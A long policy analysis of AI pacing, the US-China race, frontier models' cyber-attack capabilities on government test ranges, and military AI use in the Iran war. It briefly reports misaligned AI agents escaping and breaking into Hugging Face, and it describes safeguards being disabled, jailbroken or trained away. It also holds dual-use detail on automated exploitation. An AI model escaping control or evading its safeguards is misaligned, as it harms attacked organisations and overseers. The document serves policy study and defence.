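Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came to support it in 2026. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing like that for aircraft but thought stronger measures were premature. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and said the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a swarm of more capable misaligned agents might do.

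Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether companies kept their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

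Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. In its May paper, Anthropic had already set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 and said tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure it. In the paper's other scenario for 2028, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind, companies on both sides rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also expects Beijing to negotiate more seriously with a rival that is well ahead.

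If Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, American laboratories can delay their work by no more than the length of their lead before Chinese ones catch up, whatever speed they slow to. For example, if they had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese laboratories kept their pace, the lead would last 14 months, and the Americans would by then be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, which would require about the lead that Anthropic's paper describes. China's present lag of roughly three to six months would allow only a fraction of that time.

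Chinese progress depends on American progress, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* builds on the Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation roughly halves the Chinese lag. Chinese laboratories also adopt proven American methods and buy training data after its price has fallen. If American companies held each new model back six months for testing, Chinese laboratories would get the models they learn from six months later too, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. This suggests that slowing down would reduce the lead by less than the length of the delay, but the estimate of how much China gains by following rests mainly on a few experiments with distillation.

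Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. The policies in its paper would weaken its Chinese competitors and promote American AI abroad, which would help its sales. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slowdown could preserve the company's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's stance to pressure from cheap Chinese models, and the state-backed *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook".

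The proposal also carries a risk for Anthropic, since evaluators with the same access as employees can report embarrassing things. Anthropic's interest in the proposal doesn't make its argument wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors, writing from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a similar view of the lead. They want to extend it to gain time and bargaining power, but they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would prepare now and have companies move resources out of the riskiest research only if automated AI research crosses a set threshold.

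### When is a lead large enough?

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could relax. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she saw implied that a larger lead was always better. She thinks the obstacle is psychological, because any lead can look too small to people who expect China to catch up soon. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. Anthropic has a numerical target, but its paper does not commit the company to slowing down once the United States reaches it.

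Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and does not settle which capabilities matter, how large a lead would be dangerous or how long it would have to last. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to give them that advantage.

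Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may lose, and that fear of a rival's decisive lead may make war more likely. A race also encourages both sides to neglect safety, and if people lose control of a superintelligence, the country that built it loses along with everyone else. They think China does not yet seem bent on building superintelligence first, so an American sprint could provoke the race it is meant to win. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and in cooperation with China.

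The formula from the two-team race helps show where they disagree with Anthropic. The leader's safety is Δ / e, the gap divided by the enmity. Anthropic wants to widen the gap, and doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4, with enmity at 0.5, would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the methods used to widen the gap also doubled enmity, safety would fall back to 0.4. Export controls probably increase both the gap and enmity. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger, and knowing that would matter more than another month's difference in the benchmarks.

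### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

The two governments have done a little of what both camps recommend. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred term for the technology. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

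Trump drew back almost at once, and by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, continued the preparations and said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

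Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on overseas chips took effect. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a reversal of his position in October. He did not explain what they would be or when negotiations would start.

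It is unclear whether the Dialogue met by its November deadline. Press accounts of Shenzhen describe the leaders' talks but not a separate session of officials comparing test methods.

The incident channel will also be of limited use without domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country as a likely trigger. So far, only state laws require companies in the United States to report incidents.

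## Cyber capabilities of frontier models

The strongest frontier models can now take over a fairly well-protected simulated company network without human help. Open-weight models trail them in hacking skill by roughly four to seven months, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model that finds the same ones. Whether that is enough time depends mostly on how fast organisations install the fixes.

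### What a model adds to attack and defence

Most attacks on a network start with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker has to find or hear about a flaw, then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Getting into one machine is rarely enough, so the attacker must move through the network, preferably unnoticed, to the machines that hold the valuable data. Few people are skilled at every stage. Models can now do some of the work at each one, and their owners can run many copies at once.

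Defenders need much the same skills as attackers. A software maker can have a model search its code for flaws, confirm them by building working exploits, and draft patches, or corrected code. The worst case for a defender is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know about before the maker has had any time to fix it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a laboratory that trains a model to be excellent at programming will also make it capable of hacking, unless it takes deliberate steps to prevent that.

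### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people test attack and defence skills. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. A later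 version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, then the strongest Chinese model.

| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete takeovers, of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
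| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models, as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 did worse than Mythos Preview, which came out 100 days earlier, and slightly better than Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. That is a lag of three to five months, during which the American average rose from 22 steps to 28.5, so K3 was far behind the models it was competing with.

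K3 did worse still on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 produced no exploits of the most serious kind, which give the attacker control of the target, while the American models averaged 20 out of 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. American developers block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers presumably sees few good examples of exploit-writing.

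The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The Last Ones is an easy target. It has no security staff, no penalty for triggering an alarm, and a route that its builders planted for the attacker to find. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

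### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted attack route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers, and the testers told them only that objective.

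On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in 12 of 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a model that succeeds less than 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of solving the range in all 12.

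Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in, although they still had no passwords. AISI calls this "assumed compromise" and will correct it in the next version.

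The router error makes the test weak evidence of how well these models can get into a network from outside. The missing security team is at least as important a limitation, because a competent team might have noticed the model during the 15 hours it worked. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was no evidence that a model could evade such a team.

But many organisations have no such team. Haigh thinks the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may even be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

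The same model looks less capable in tests on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes exercises in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". That result is relevant to OpenAI's highest danger rating, "Critical", which applies to models that can, for example, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

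### How far followers trail in hacking

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months combines results from two kinds of test. On short exercises that each isolate one skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range that tests long attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks is more than seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the range results as weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges and many short exercises.

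Other testers get similar figures. CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but only level with an older model, GPT-5.2, in general ability. Lyptus Research estimated from 291 tasks that open models lag by 5.7 months on average, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking task a leading model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the leader can.

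Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the longest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. It reported on 16 October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from October, the comparison is with closed models from March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

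Anthropic's tests fit this reading. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The difference is small enough to be chance. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, so it took a little over four months to match Mythos Preview on this benchmark. Two months later, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. The four-month and six-month estimates may therefore describe the same event.

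Models sometimes differ more in price than in skill. AISI estimates that a full-length run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who doesn't mind failing often could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A software patch gives attackers a strong clue to the flaw it fixes, which leaves anyone who has not yet installed it exposed. Defenders could once count on attackers needing days or weeks to work out the flaw from the patch.

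Anthropic's researchers measured how long defenders have to install a fix before a model can exploit the flaw, using flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 repaired Firefox flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It also built eight exploits for 21 flaws in the core of Windows, and SecurityWeek reports that it finished all eight within 18 hours. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90% of a company's machines, and machines that nobody has restarted are forced to restart only on day 11. The Firefox tests used one component of the browser on its own, so an attacker would still have had to defeat the browser's other protections.

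Epoch AI tested an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, against the whole Firefox browser. It gave the model a version of Firefox and the code changes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since made public. The model built a working attack on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 to build, and let a malicious web page read files on a visitor's computer, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The attacks also relied on an unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

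The same approach failed on Chrome, even after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. However, Anthropic's researchers got the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an attack on Chrome for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. They had given the model information about two known flaws, whereas Epoch AI's model had to find usable flaws itself. Telling a model which flaws to use can apparently make an attack much cheaper.

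Firefox is also one of the better cases, because it updates itself and the median wait between a public repair and the release containing it was 19 days for the flaws that Anthropic studied. Companies typically take many weeks or months to repair their software, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They may delay because a repair can crash a system and installing it may mean shutting the system down for a while. Digital Today, however, cites Google's finding that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten.

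### Project Glasswing and the head start

In April, Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale but gave some of the world's largest technology companies early use of it, through Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own products. Rival AI laboratories also took part, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Within days, OpenAI expanded a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

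Better models and better ways of directing them changed Mozilla's security work within a few months, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla published 423 security fixes in April alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90 day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead*.

Most organisations had no access, including nearly all the hospitals, town councils and small manufacturers that Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had in mind when she warned in an open letter that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size. They still benefit when an organisation with access fixes a product they use, such as a browser or an operating system. This does not help with software written only for them, or with old equipment whose maker has stopped issuing fixes. Access depends on which partners an American company chooses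 and, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic, on the US government's permission.

A worked example shows the value of such a head start. It assumes that an open-weight model matches the leader after 180 days, that a software maker needs 14 days to write a fix, and that a slow organisation installs it 90 days after release. These three figures are hypothetical. The example also uses a 19-day wait for release, taken from Anthropic's Firefox study, and an 11-day update time, taken from Windows.

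| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The leader's model can find a certain kind of flaw, and selected partners start to use it |
| 30 | A partner finds such a flaw in a widely used program and tells the maker |
| 44 | The maker publishes the corrected code, which reveals the flaw |
| 63 | Users receive the corrected version |
| 74 | The last of the automatically updated computers restarts with the repair in place |
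| 153 | The slow organisation installs the repair |
| 180 | Anyone can download a model as capable as the leader's was on day 0 |

In this example, even the slow organisation is safe from the new open-weight model, with 27 days to spare. But between days 44 and 153 it is exposed to anyone who already has a model as capable as the leader's, including anyone who has bypassed the safeguards of a closed model.

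The margin shrinks quickly if the lag is shorter or the partner finds the flaw later. A repair has to begin early enough for the last user to install it before the follower arrives, so the latest safe day to find the flaw is

lag − (time to write the repair + time to release it + time to install it)

With a lag of 180 days, the partner would have to find the flaw by day 136 to protect automatically updated computers and by day 57 to protect the slow organisation. With a lag of 120 days, the deadlines would be day 76 and day −3, the second of which falls before the partner had the model. GLM-5.3 came out 129 days after Mythos Preview, which would have left the partner about six days to find the flaw in time for the slow organisation.

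After day 180, the head start is over for flaws that the leader's day-0 model could find. From then on, an attacker needs a day or two after a repair is published to exploit the flaw, while users need weeks to install the repair. Software makers can shorten that delay. Mozilla has moved its small updates from about monthly to about weekly, and Epoch AI advises makers to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them and to avoid publishing repairs together when an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

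### Does attack or defence gain more?

AI may favour defenders, because a software maker can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and a repaired flaw is gone for every user who updates. Mozilla's 423 fixes are one sign that this works. British government pilots have used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's escaped agents, and its head, Clem Delangue, believes that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

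An attacker, though, needs only one unrepaired flaw. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing the weights of dangerous models, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn is more hopeful that models can find and fix flaws across the industry in time, but also thinks getting the fixes installed is the hard part.

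Both sides are probably right about different targets. A browser maker with its own security engineers, automatic updates and early access to the best models should gain an advantage over attackers. A hospital with old machines, no security team at night and no access to the best models should fall further behind, whoever wins the contest between models. The NCSC's advice, which Haigh admits is not new, follows the same logic: take unneeded systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours, watch for intruders and disconnect equipment that nobody can update.

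In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and public bodies, with 80–90% of the work automated, according to Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025). China denies involvement. The hackers stole data from four of the targets, which is a good success rate if adding a target takes almost no work, though it would be poor for a spy agency choosing its targets with care.

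RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* notes that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. Criminals may prefer these models because they are more capable, but Anthropic and OpenAI can also monitor their customers and publish the misuse they find. Nobody has equivalent records for models running on criminals' own machines, so the documented cases probably understate how much attackers use open-weight models.

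### When the same ability reaches open weights

There are already signs that hackers are using open-source AI. Hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In August the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

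Once a developer releases a model's weights, the only safeguard left is whatever training the model has had to refuse harmful requests, and others can reverse that training. Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused far less but kept most of its normal abilities. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, but AISI, which sells no models, also considers such training easy to reverse.

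Chinese developers have begun to respond to the cyber risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of it. A delay gives defenders more time but doesn't make the model less dangerous.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and an otherwise similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

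The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded four times in five and beat its predecessor. This fits AISI's view that hacking skill comes largely from general ability. Filtering has an advantage over trained refusals because a user cannot unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. The user would have to teach the model, which takes data, skill and computing power. It is unclear how much of each would be needed to close the 9.5-point gap, and it may not be much.

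Moonshot's restraint also helps only until another laboratory releases an unfiltered model of similar strength, because attackers can choose the most dangerous model available. Governments could require the same restraint of every laboratory. Beijing's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how these rules would fit with the draft's exemption for technology already published as open source. The American government's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk reportedly don't yet cover open models. Haigh expects open models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's to become available during 2027.

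## Military uses of frontier models

Armed forces need frontier models for some jobs, such as hacking or reading large volumes of intelligence, but for others, such as steering a drone, they can use software small enough to run on the drone. One test is whether a model six months older would do the job noticeably worse. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly three to six months, so the American lead helps only with jobs where a model that much older would do noticeably worse.

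| Job | Usual kind of AI | Likely gain from a model six months newer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone through jamming | Small vision model on the drone | Almost none |
| Spotting vehicles in drone video | Vision model trained on military images | Small |
| Searching and summarising intelligence reports | Large language model | Moderate |
| Drafting plans and ranking targets | Large language model fed by other systems | Moderate, and hard to measure |
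| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Frontier model working as an agent | Large |
| Weapons research | Frontier model, often with specialised software | Possibly very large, with little public evidence so far |

### Ukraine's drones

A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, which Russian jammers often cut in the last few hundred metres before the target. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and a small vision model on the drone tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it without the radio.

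Polyakova gives no source for the rise in strike success from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. Her range is close to an earlier one from Kateryna Bondar, who wrote in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that autonomous navigation raised success from 10–20% to 70–80%. If drones succeed or fail independently, a unit needs 11 of them for at least a 90% chance of a hit at a 20% success rate, but only two at 80%. Many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley.

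Guidance software, which takes over after a person has chosen the target, performs better than software that has to find the target itself. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, said automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The American system used in Iran had a similar weakness, identifying objects correctly only about 60% of the time.

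### Maven in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American military used the Maven Smart System to help run its part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to build software that searches drone video for possible targets. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

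CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources for the Middle East. Vision models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. The user then compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

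The language model was added later. Palantir and Anthropic brought Claude to classified networks in late 2024. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It also drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times.

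An anonymous official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Together these would make targeting fifty times faster, but nobody has published measurements to support that figure. The best-documented gain came from army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Those exercises were mostly or wholly over before Claude arrived, so better data handling and vision models probably account for most of the gain. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If they no longer had to gather data, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis, even with no language model.

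American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, called this nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. The two comparisons can hardly both describe strikes, because by Cooper's comparison the 2003 assault reached more than half this scale without Maven. The tenfold figure may refer to how quickly staff can process new targets, whereas an opening assault mostly hits targets that planners prepared in advance.

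The total reached 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The drop from the first day suggests that something other than targeting speed, perhaps a shortage of worthwhile targets or weapons, limited the pace by then. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed.

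It is unclear which language model assisted US operations in the Iran war. Stanley said in a sworn statement in June that a government version of xAI's Grok had made operations more efficient in the war, in which Maven helped strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). But Fortune (2026) reported a week into the war that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and other reports credit Claude. Stanley made the statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, which he wanted to keep running.

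Whichever model it was, a rival could soon download one as good. By July, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was beating Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot published, and Opus 4.8 is newer than any Claude on sale in February. Downloading a model would not give a rival Maven's connections to 179 data sources or the people who know how to use them, which took seven years to build.

### Too little classified compute

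The United States has about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute, yet its military ran short of it in a war against a much weaker opponent. Use of language models in Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, up 4,425%, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million. Classified use of Maven grew by 89% in a month and unclassified use by 38%.

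Stanley called compute "a bottleneck" in DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. The military can't simply rent more from an ordinary commercial cloud, because models that handle secrets have to run on separate, protected networks, and engineers have to adapt each model to those networks. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put their technology on them.

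The Pentagon also plans its own data centres, in three sizes. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train models on classified data, regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt them to local needs, and movable units of up to one megawatt would run them near the fighting. Stanley hopes to train the largest models in the national centres. That looks optimistic if a centre has only 100 megawatts, a tenth of what the biggest commercial sites draw.

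Data centres are also targets. Early in the war, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes a retired general who called a wartime shortage of compute "catastrophic".

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports that UN and Iranian officials count at least 168 dead, including over 100 children under 12. Other counts range from just over 150 to at least 175.

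The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials have described much of it to journalists. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 walls separated it from the compound, and it had its own website. The American targeting database still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

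No evidence has emerged that an AI system chose the school by itself. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was the likelier cause, and former officials told Semafor much the same. But Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list and that nobody had checked the list properly. A later Bloomberg investigation, relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, reported that some staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed the rush to prepare an overwhelming first assault and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

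Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. It has since built tools that check old intelligence for signs that a target should be ruled out. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

The stale record is enough to explain how the school got onto a target list, since a slower process using the same database could have made the same mistake. AI is more relevant to why nobody removed it. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, and people who handle targets at close to that rate have less time to question each one, even after weeks of preparation. A more capable language model might have found the school's website, but only if someone had set it to search.

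### How a lead gets lost on the way to the armed forces

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had earlier accepted those limits but now wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", arguing that a supplier should not restrict what the law allows. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars contractors from using its models in military work. Fortune reported that the armed forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran.

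*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. He added that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael is a party to the dispute, but the move suggests that the leading American models can replace one another in this kind of work. As of September, an appeals court in Washington had not yet ruled on one of the government's two supply-chain designations.

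Some military work could not easily move away from Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove them from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos throughout. Its officials argued that the Pentagon would find flaws in its own systems much more slowly without the model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

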